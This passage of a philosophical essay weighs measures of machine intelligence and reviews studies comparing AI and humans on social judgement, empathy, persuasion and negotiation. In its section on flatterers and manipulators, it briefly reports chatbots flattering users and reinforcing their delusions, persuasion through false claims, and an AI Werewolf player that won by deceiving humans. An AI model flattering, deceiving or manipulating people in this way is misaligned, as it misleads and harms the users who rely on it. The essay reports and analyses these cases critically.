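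For the same reason, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little universal intelligence. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because many simple environments have patterns that such a table can capture. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

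Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence runs from random behaviour to AIXI without referring to people. They weren't sure where people would fall on it. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

If the universal intelligence measure is right, "this machine is more intelligent than any human" is a comparison of two numbers. Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can get ever closer to the true value without revealing how close it is. This makes the comparison harder to check, but the comparison could still be true.

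### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in chess command can describe chess in one word. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that determines the language.

They hoped that the choice of reference machine wouldn't matter much. Any such machine can imitate any other with a translating program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any complexity. But the choice can still matter in the toy case. Suppose another reference machine swaps the complexities, so that the first environment has complexity 5 and the second has complexity 3.

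A: 0.9/32 + 0.1/8 ≈ 0.041

B: 0.5/32 + 1.0/8 ≈ 0.141

B is now well ahead, although neither agent has changed. The switch changed each complexity by only two bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight. A hundred-bit translator, about as long as a thirteen-letter word, could change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or roughly 10^30.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some choice of reference machine.

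Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI, supposedly the perfect agent, can score close to zero. In one possible environment, the first action AIXI takes leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99, because all the other environments share the remaining 1 per cent. They conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

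That verdict is a little strong for how anyone would actually use the measure, because nobody would choose these rigged machines except to prove a point. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. A 2010 attempt used how easily machines can simulate one another to look for a stable average, but no such average exists. One could insist on a machine with a short translator to some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. All the machines a sensible person would choose may still agree about very capable agents, but that agreement would depend partly on a human idea of what is sensible.

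Some supporters of the general approach also reject using Occam's razor to set the weights. For example, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but not weighting the results this way.

### Twenty people against a simple program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a machine the same test, which they had based on universal intelligence. The test is a sort of board game. The player moves between cells while two characters, Good and Evil, follow repeating routes and leave positive or negative rewards in the cells they visit. Players have to work out which character is which. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random would average about 0.

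Twenty students and staff from a university department each played seven games, on boards with three to nine cells. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation, also played them. The researchers gave the characters neutral symbols so that people couldn't use knowledge the program lacked. A skull for Evil, for instance, would have revealed which character it was.

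People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, which was not a significant difference. Both did worse when the characters followed more complex routes.

The contest was not perfectly fair, because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings to find a good one for Q-learning, whereas people played without preparation. The test was also short and much simpler than the theory behind it. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they mainly blamed the test and concluded that the scores failed to show the real difference between Q-learning and a person.

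That is surely right, but to reach this conclusion they needed an opinion, independent of the test, about who was more intelligent. Early thermometer makers also had to start from what people could feel, but their instruments eventually became reliable enough for people to correct those feelings. Universal intelligence hasn't reached that stage, because when the formula's results conflict with common sense about whether a professor is cleverer than Q-learning, people trust common sense.

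Legg and Hutter rely on common sense in the same way. They support their definition by noting that it ranks some simple agents as we would intuitively expect. They also remark that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth, which they clearly take as a reason not to use that measure. So premise 1 holds in a weaker form. The formula doesn't mention humans, but people judge whether it measures *intelligence* by cases they already understand.

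Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the problem was the heavy weight given to simple environments. A test weighted this way consists largely of simple patterns and leaves little room for building on what one has learned or dealing with others. Good and Evil follow their routes and ignore the player. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo suggested adding other agents, but noticed that this would be circular, because a game's difficulty depends on how intelligent the other players are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Doing well among unintelligent players would not show social intelligence.

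One proposed solution is to evolve the other players, starting with a generation of mostly very simple agents. The agents compete and cooperate, those that do badly are more likely to die, and their replacements come from what the previous round produced. Each generation should then be a more demanding society than the last. This avoids human judges, but nobody knows how to do it on a realistic scale. Such a society also might not develop anything like tact or friendship, so an agent could excel in it and still lack the social skills needed among humans.

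### Learning quickly instead of doing well

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and he thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can give a system as much skill as they like by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone doesn't show how well the system copes with anything new. If two people learn Portuguese to the same standard in a year, but one of them already spoke Spanish, the other is probably the better learner, though an exam at the end of the year would not reveal this.

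Chollet uses this to explain why people stop being impressed once a computer can play chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have learned many other things instead. Deep Blue didn't acquire its skill that way, so its chess is better evidence of its builders' intelligence than of its own. Chollet therefore denies that these people are unfairly changing their standards, and argues that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless that task is learning many different skills.

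Legg and Hutter had considered efficiency earlier and decided to leave it out. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it *more* intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to counting the size of the hardware, but a weaker one to counting how much experience an agent needs. Agents that learn quickly already score higher on their measure, because slow learners miss rewards while they are still learning. The two definitions therefore differ mainly in which resources they take into account.

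That disagreement also affects the tests. Chollet's paper introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a later version in which a system has to find its way around unfamiliar interactive environments. This version measures efficiency by the number of actions the system takes, which the paper calls an "opinionated decision" because it combines data, time, computing power and risk into a single number. Other choices could give very different results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares cost with performance on the puzzles and finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. A machine that takes very few actions might use an enormous amount of electricity, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

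People also play a much larger part in Chollet's approach than in Legg and Hutter's. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only knowledge close to what humans are born with, because a comparison of learners is unfair if one has a head start, and he describes the result as a measure of a "human-like form" of intelligence. A system beats the test in *ARC-AGI-3* when it needs no more actions than people do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such tests may measure a knack for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to that alone.

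The doubt seems justified for superintelligence, which Bostrom defined by performance. Suppose a machine that had studied every peace negotiation on record could negotiate better than anyone alive, but took longer than a child to learn a new card game. It might not be very intelligent by Chollet's definition, but it would still be a superhuman negotiator. Learning efficiency seems even less relevant to wisdom, because people don't generally think a seventy-year-old is less wise for having taken seventy years to become so.

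### The argument against a single ranking

Perhaps these proposals run into trouble because there is no single quantity to find. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue for this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Their target is what they call the *linear model*, which places chess programs, people and superintelligent machines at different points along one line. We can set out their argument like this:

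1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
2. There are very many kinds of goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others.
3. No list of these kinds is privileged, and neither is any way of weighting them.

So no single ranking of minds by intelligence is privileged.

The first premise is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition and is broad enough to cover octopuses as well as people. Chollet might want more emphasis on learning, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel can treat learning a new skill as one more thing a mind may be good or bad at, so this difference in emphasis matters little.

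Human abilities are narrow. We can't detect electric fields in water, dodge softballs while hovering, or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Nearly all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. A dolphin that tested us there would think very little of us, and we may be making the same mistake when we test other minds in places that suit people.

However, minds can have many abilities and still be usefully ranked. If minds that were good at one thing were always good at everything else, almost any choice of abilities and weights would put them in the same order. The general factor in human test scores makes this partly true of people, and it seems to be true of language models to a considerable extent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a single scale loses much information *to the extent* that abilities correlate weakly. Their argument is therefore stronger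 when we compare a person with a bat or a language model than when we compare two language models.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose someone divides mental life into types of task, gives each a weight, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that somebody else could always produce a roughly equally plausible model with a very different result. It isn't even clear which tasks belong on the list. Engineers who tried to make computers pick out a cup in a cluttered kitchen discovered that this takes very sophisticated processing, but it may not belong in the same total as solving a crossword.

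Legg and Hutter's formula includes every computable environment and weights them all by a single rule. But that rule needs a reference machine, so the formula doesn't provide the privileged weights. Leike and Hutter's results are therefore some of the best evidence for the third premise.

On this account, AI systems have *strange intelligence*, a pattern of strengths and failures that differs from ours. "Familiar" intelligence resembles our own, to varying degrees. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an octopus's is more familiar than a language model's, because octopuses, like us, have to find food and mates. A machine that gives the answers we would give but reaches them differently is familiar in its behavior but strange in its inner workings.

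This affects how much we should infer from a mistake. On the linear model, a program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle must be far less intelligent than a small child. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without showing that people are stupid. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which programs misclassified images that researchers had altered too subtly for people to notice. The programs were responding consistently to real features that people couldn't see. The Go program that loses to a ring of stones has the same kind of blind spot.

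The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, argues that an AI may jump far ahead of people in some areas while it is still far behind in others. She concludes that anyone who waits for a machine with roughly human abilities as a warning that a superior one is coming could wait too long.

### When the weights don't matter

The premises support the claim that no single ranking of *all* minds is privileged. But one mind is sometimes simply more intelligent than another, because every weighting ranks it higher.

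Suppose we score minds from 0 to 10 in mathematics, engineering and dealing with people. A person scores (6, 6, 6), a lopsided machine scores (10, 10, 2), and an all-round machine scores (9, 9, 7). The table shows their weighted averages for different weights on dealing with people, with the remaining weight split equally between mathematics and engineering.

| Mind | Dealing with people counts 10% | 33% | 60% |
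|---|---|---|---|
| Person (6, 6, 6) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Lopsided machine (10, 10, 2) | 9.2 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| All-round machine (9, 9, 7) | 8.8 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The lopsided machine scores higher than the person overall if dealing with people counts for less than half, and lower if it counts for more. So whether it is more intelligent than the person depends on the weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say. But the all-round machine scores higher than the person under any weights, because its lowest score is 7, so its weighted average is never below 7, and the person's is always 6.

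This relation is called *dominance*. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in some. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores within each domain, so the all-round machine would still be ahead everywhere if we replaced the scores with ranks. A dominant mind also never gets a lower total under more complicated ways of combining scores, such as one that penalizes any serious weakness, as long as doing better in a domain never lowers the total.

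Bostrom's definition partly escapes the argument against linear models because his phrase "virtually all domains of interest" relies on something close to dominance. A superintelligence in this sense only has to be far ahead of us in nearly every domain that matters, rather than further along a single line. We can judge "far ahead" separately in each domain, by the standards of mathematics in mathematics and those of negotiation in negotiation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would still drop the word "superintelligence", and they predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built so differently from us. But that prediction is about which machines will exist, and they couldn't call such a superintelligence unlikely if the description had no meaning.

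The escape is only partial because "virtually all" is weaker than "all". Suppose there are a hundred domains, and a machine beats the best person by 9 to 6 in ninety-seven of them but loses by 2 to 6 in the other three. The person scores higher overall only if those three domains carry more than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43 per cent. It would be absurd to give that much weight to juggling, whistling and recognising birdsong, but some people would think it about right for kindness, judgement and knowing when to keep quiet.

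Dominance also depends on how finely we divide the domains, because each further division adds a domain in which the weaker mind might be better. The all-round machine's 7 for dealing with people might be the average of a 10 for persuading strangers and a 4 for comforting friends. If the person scores 6 for both, the machine is worse at comforting friends and no longer dominates.

Leike and Hutter proved that if the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. For any two agents that act differently in some situation that affects their rewards, there is an environment that leads to this situation and then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts like the first, and nothing to one that acts like the second. The first agent does better there, however badly it does elsewhere. Another environment favors the second agent in the same way.

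So no machine could be better than us at everything, if "everything" includes worlds like that one. Somebody has to choose a shorter list of domains before we can say that a machine dominates us.

### Domains of interest to whom?

Bostrom's definition covers only domains "of interest", presumably to humans. It therefore still depends on people, even if performance within each domain is scored without reference to them.

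This dependence on people is fairly harmless by itself. A planet is habitable if people could live on it, so "habitable" is a thoroughly human-centred concept. But given what people need, Venus is uninhabitable, and would be even if nobody had ever looked. In the same way, once people have settled which domains matter to them, there can be a definite answer to whether a machine surpasses them in those domains. The fact that humans wrote the list therefore doesn't support premise 2 of the calibration argument, that a concept with human content doesn't apply determinately far beyond human cases. However, "better" must have a clear meaning in each domain on the list, and that is much easier to show for engineering than for comforting a friend.

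A list can also leave out most of what people care about, and Vallor thinks this has already happened. AGI used to mean a machine equivalent to the human mind, but OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vallor calls this change a "bait-and-switch" because it removes everything that nobody pays for from the definition of intelligence. Someone who spends the afternoon playing with their child is behaving intelligently, but they aren't completing a task with a market price, and Vallor thinks they shouldn't be searching for the most efficient solution either.

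In 2023, Vallor put a version of this objection to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Bengio asked in reply whether Vallor didn't think that the brain is a machine. This seems to miss the point, because even if the brain is a machine, it could do many things that are not on the list of tasks.

The objection is somewhat weaker against OpenAI's definition. Nurses, diplomats, teachers and judges all do paid work that takes a good deal of social skill and perhaps some wisdom, so a machine would need more than fast calculation to outperform them. But "most" economically valuable work could leave these jobs out. Even if it included them, a market would value a judge's judgement by the judge's salary and give no value to the unpaid judgement of, say, an aunt. Vallor is right that someone who adopts this list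 and then announces that machines have surpassed people is claiming much less than they seem to be.

Academics' interests, like those of employers, can shape the list of tasks that count as intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that much talk of general intelligence favours the tasks that graduate students and professors in rich Western countries pride themselves on doing well. An academic might therefore regard a machine as nearly superhuman even if it couldn't calm a frightened horse.

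Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on the company's website in September 2026. Pachocki (2026) writes that the intelligence that deep learning produces is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". He adds that a machine doesn't have to match every human capability to become very useful or very dangerous, and that it "just needs to surpass enough of them".

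Elsewhere in the essay, Pachocki does compare machines with humans, describing machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" and an alien intellect "exceeding our own". These comparisons are consistent with his first remark if it only rules out a single scale. We can compare the lopsided machine with a person in mathematics and in dealing with people, even if there is no answer to which is more intelligent overall. And "enough of them" requires much less than dominance. The lopsided machine might transform engineering, or do terrible damage, even with a score of 2 for dealing with people. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, adds that a machine doesn't need to be better than us at everything to make itself better at everything, since being good at AI research might be enough.

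It can be clear whether a machine is dangerous even when it is unclear whether it is superintelligent. The question of superintelligence still matters, because someone deciding whether to take a machine's advice about their marriage needs to know more than whether it is powerful.

Pachocki also reports that as machines surpass people in more respects, it is getting harder to tell how capable they are. One reason is that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. Developers' priorities also affect which abilities improve. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it focused on that, but the company considers work on AI research and safety more urgent. A machine's abilities therefore partly reflect what its developers wanted and what they knew how to measure. We should expect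 its lead over people to be largest in domains like programming, where a computer can check the answers, and smallest or least certain where people can't agree on what a good answer is.

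## What it would mean to exceed humans in social skill

Social skill is the ability to deal well with others, but people often disagree about what counts as dealing well. Bostrom's 1998 definition still requires a superintelligence to have much more social skill than the best human. Whether this requirement makes sense depends on what social skill consists of and whether any measure of it works above the human range.

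The psychologist Edward Thorndike popularised the idea of social intelligence in 1920, when he divided intelligence into the abilities to handle ideas, objects and people. He described social intelligence, the ability to handle people, as the ability to "understand and manage" them and "to act wisely in human relations". A person can do some of these things without the others, as when a shy novelist understands people but doesn't manage them, or a blackmailer manages people but doesn't act wisely.

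Social skill can be divided further into five abilities, all of which a manager needs when she tells her team that their project is over. She has to *read others' states of mind* to notice who is frightened and who is merely annoyed. She has to *judge what the situation calls for*, such as whether to tell everyone together or one at a time. She needs *influence* to get them to finish the paperwork, and *cooperation* to share out the remaining work in a way that suits everybody. She also has to *keep their trust*, so she shouldn't promise them new jobs that she may not be able to find. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A con artist, for example, may be excellent at reading and influencing people but very bad at keeping their trust.

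Psychologists had trouble showing that any of this was separate from general ability. *Intelligence, Social*, an encyclopedia article, describes an early test from George Washington University that covered judgement in social situations, memory for names and faces, observation of human behaviour, and sense of humour. David Wechsler, who designed some of the best-known IQ tests, thought that social intelligence was just general intelligence applied to social situations. Several studies also failed to show that the early tests measured what they were supposed to. Landy, in *History, Her Story*, calls the research up to the early 1960s a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with one ill-conceived test from 1926. According to *Social Intelligence* (2019), a handbook chapter, most research on the subject has followed an analogy with IQ. That may be part of the trouble,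 because a written test with right and wrong answers requires vocabulary, memory and reasoning, so people who do well on IQ tests would probably do well on it too.

We can infer little about machines from correlations among human abilities. A clever adult has also spent decades being teased, comforted and turned down by other people, and a machine could be clever without that experience. So even if Wechsler was right about humans, a machine with far more general ability than us might not have far more social skill.

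### Marks for agreeing with the panel

Many social tests are *consensus-scored*, which means that the correct answers are the ones that a panel or a majority of people chose.

In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots a test of this kind. It describes 12 awkward situations at work, each with four possible responses, and the test-taker picks the best and the worst. In one, you and a teammate are arguing heatedly about how to do a shared task. You can suggest an uninvolved colleague as mediator, postpone the discussion, refute your teammate's arguments to make them give in, or insist on your own position. The test's developers had 109 experienced consultants in team development rate how effective each response would be, and based the answer key on those ratings.

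Test-takers gain a point for each choice that matches the key and lose a point for choosing the panel's worst response as the best, or its best as the worst. Other choices score nothing. The maximum score is 24. Each chatbot took the test ten times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft's Copilot 17.5 and you.com's assistant 16.8. All three did significantly better than 276 pilot applicants, a group that does particularly well on such tests, who averaged 14.2. ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same as the applicants.

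These chatbots are long out of date, but the scoring would have the same problem with any later model. Suppose an adviser understands teams better than the panel does. In one situation, the adviser sees that the panel's favourite response would humiliate the teammate, so the adviser chooses the panel's second favourite and loses one point. In another, the adviser sees that the panel has the best and worst responses the wrong way round, and reversing them loses two points instead of gaining two. The adviser scores 24 − 1 − 4 = 19, slightly below Claude's average, while a chatbot that had only learned what team consultants tend to recommend could score 24.

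In situation 9, no chatbot chose the response the expert panel rated best in any of its ten runs, while 59 per cent of the applicants did. The chatbots were probably wrong, but they would have received the same scores if their choices had all reflected something the experts had missed.

Consensus scoring lets a machine beat individual people. The pooled opinion of 109 experts is probably better than that of nearly any one of them, so a machine that always matched it would judge better than almost everybody, though it couldn't score higher than the panel. Mittelstädt and colleagues acknowledge that a high score also means agreement with Western experts, and that the same answers might be poor advice elsewhere.

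Some tests take their answer key from a theory instead. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests of how well people understand and manage emotions. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people the developers first tried the tests on. Experts had decided the answers to only one of the five. In another, test-takers say what Alfonso is most likely to feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace. The answer key follows a theory about which ways of seeing a situation produce which emotions.

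Scoring a test by a theory can be better than scoring it by a panel, but anyone whose understanding goes beyond the theory still loses marks. One of the tests covers handling other people's emotions at work, and its developers wrote the 20 questions so that each of five styles of managing conflict is correct four times. Someone who believed that competing with an upset colleague never helps would lose a fifth of the marks, even if they were right.

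Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the answers. People averaged 63 per cent on these and 62 per cent on the originals. Because the new versions are marked against ChatGPT-4's answers, a person who understood emotions better than ChatGPT-4 would lose marks wherever their answers differed.

Skill at reading others' states of mind is easier to judge, because there is usually a fact about what somebody thinks. Researchers often test it with stories, for instance about a person who doesn't know that someone has moved her keys. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a comparison of GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat them at understanding irony, hints and strange stories, matched them on false beliefs, and did worse only at recognising a faux pas. Once everyone gets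 these stories right, they can't show who is better, but predicting real people would be a harder test. If a machine could predict what you were about to say more reliably than your spouse could, it would be better than your spouse at reading you, and we wouldn't need a panel of judges to establish that.

### Kind words from a machine

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI replies to 101 Reddit posts asking for support. Raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy, and those of three language models between 4.14 and 4.20. A review cited in the paper found that all 19 available comparisons favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply is rated more empathic than about 70 per cent of human ones.

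Professional experience doesn't seem to close the gap in perceived compassion between humans and AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments, with 556 raters in total, in which people rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. They preferred the AI replies even when they knew which ones an AI had written. But according to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, people rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it, and they still prefer human empathy even if they have to wait for it.

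Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the text of the replies to explain the high ratings. They identified ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, telling them that their feelings are normal, giving advice, and describing a similar experience. The models usually began by paraphrasing and reassuring, then moved on to advice and information. One template of this sort fitted 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies in the main samples, and it covered nearly all of the text in those replies. The human replies varied much more. In a second set of replies, 68 per cent of the popular human ones included something from the writer's own life, whereas the models in the first set never did this.

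The raters judged one reply at a time, and a formula can work very well once. If a friend followed the same formula in responding to your divorce, your lost job and your sick dog, you might start to wonder whether they were listening. Ratings of single replies can't show how a machine would do over ten years of acquaintance, and people use much of their social skill in maintaining such long relationships.

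The psychologist Mark Thornton gives a less grand explanation in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2026). In 1906, Francis Galton asked hundreds of people at a livestock fair to guess an animal's weight, and the average was closer than most individual guesses. Thornton thinks AI empathy works in much the same way. Language models learn from how millions of people console each other, and the averaging removes the clumsy parts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he calls the mechanism "mundane" and sees no reason to consider it superhuman.

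The explanation is plausible, but the machines could still be better than most people at writing these replies, just as the average guess was better than most of the guesses. Thornton's analogy does suggest a limit, because averaging cancels errors that people make independently, but not those they share. If nearly everyone offers advice too soon, an average of everyone will too. Galton could compare the guesses at the fair with the animal's actual weight. With empathy there are only the ratings, and raters who share a fault may like a reply for having it.

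Thornton separately objects to using such machines because he thinks empathic AI resembles a placebo. Even if it clearly makes people feel better, he argues, that might not justify giving it to them. This is an ethical argument, and someone who accepts it could still think the machine is more skilled at comforting people than they are themselves.

### Counting changed minds

An *outcome measure* scores an agent's results, such as winning at chess, regardless of what judges think of its methods. For social skill, the largest experiments have measured changes in people's views.

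*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people had short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents were also given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was therefore more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time (1.812/2.812). Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people.

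The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with personal details than without them. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, not 0.04, so the experiment doesn't establish that personal details helped. This matters because adapting what you say to the listener is much closer to the ordinary idea of social skill than arguing well in general.

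A far larger experiment found that tailoring helps very little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Giving the models information about the person increased the change in opinion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked much better, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and so did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. So the techniques that seem to need the most social skill were among the least effective, at least when these models used them.

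Unlike either of those experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion, in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the best performers from a three-week persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and professional canvassers whose careers had typically included about 10,000 conversations. The researchers offered cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had eight paid hours to prepare. Some of them came back for a second round after training with the AI that had beaten them.

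| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also raised more real money than human canvassers did. In one experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser added 6.6 pence to the average donation compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and talking to the AI added 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

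In text conversations between strangers, this is superhuman persuasion. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points. In Bostrom's terms, this looks like superhuman speed rather than superhuman quality. Wilks doubted that a superfast diplomat would be very successful, but the extra speed helped a lot in these conversations.

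Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted the same people five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Friends, doctors or experienced negotiators might do better than these strangers did.

### A flatterer, a manipulator and a mediator

A flatterer, a manipulator and a mediator whom both sides trust can all change people's minds, but such influence may not be enough for social skill.

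A flatterer tells every customer that their poems are wonderful. This takes some skill at reading people, since different customers want to hear different things, and it would earn excellent ratings. Chatbots have the same tendency. An article from the Association for Psychological Science describes how agreeable systems can reinforce what users already believe, including delusions in extreme cases. But the flatterer misjudges what the situation calls for, because a customer about to quit a job to write poetry needs a different answer. A satisfaction survey taken that day would not detect this mistake, though one taken a year later might.

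The manipulator changes minds with false claims, and measures of persuasion hardly distinguish this from honest argument. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes in opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt lied to. Some games reward deception directly. In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) describes an AI player that had the highest win rate in games with 16 human volunteers and attracted the fewest of their votes. One could instead grade players by how closely they match skilled humans, as *Beyond Survival* (2025) does for speeches and votes in games of this kind. But a player with a better strategy than those humans would lose marks,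 as it would with the panel.

The mediator is the most interesting case because the parties keep the power to refuse. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web address. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may also want to finish quickly. After some of the pairs had reached a deal, a language model interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a new agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it.

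Both sides accepted in 87 per cent of cases. People in these pairs were also more satisfied with the final agreement than people who had negotiated without the mediator, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. The model rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that people almost never included in their own agreements. Older software for improving finished deals had done far worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it. Yang and Nyarko's own experiment shows that the machine was useful, but it had no human mediator for comparison. The closest evidence on whether a machine can mediate better than a person comes from the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafted statements for groups of people who disagreed. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator.

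These cases differ partly in whether people would mind learning how they were influenced. The poet would mind learning that the flatterer praises everyone, and the manipulator's victims would be furious. The two negotiators could read a full description of the mediator's method in advance and still want to use it. Influence can pass this test without being open at the time. A tactful host who steers the conversation away from a guest's divorce doesn't announce it, but the guest wouldn't resent finding out afterwards. The test is only a rough guide, because people sometimes resent a friend who was right. And if people's reactions decide the matter, social skill becomes partly response-dependent, as colour is on many accounts.

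Influence is one part of social skill and a poor measure of the rest. A con artist has real social skills, even if we disapprove of how they use them, but can't keep the trust of people who know about the con. Trust is useful even for ruthless purposes. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines 4,000 games of Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe, and finds that building rapport and reassuring other players were among the best predictors of success.

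Agents with similar total winnings can also behave differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares three kinds of bargainer whose overall results could look similar. Agents that calculated their best move from probabilities bargained aggressively and often refused offers, people made concessions because they wanted to be fair, and language models accepted most offers. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), active listening and sympathetic questions were the main approach in 30 per cent of human cases and in fewer than 5 per cent for any of the models. Someone who deals with the same partner every week would want to know how that partner behaves as well as the final price.

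A machine could therefore be far better than any human at influencing people, about as good at reading them, and worse at keeping their trust. Whether it then had more social skill than a human would depend on how we weight the parts. To dominate us in social skill, it would have to be at least as good as us in all five parts, and persuasion experiments measure only one of them.

### Does social skill need something at stake?

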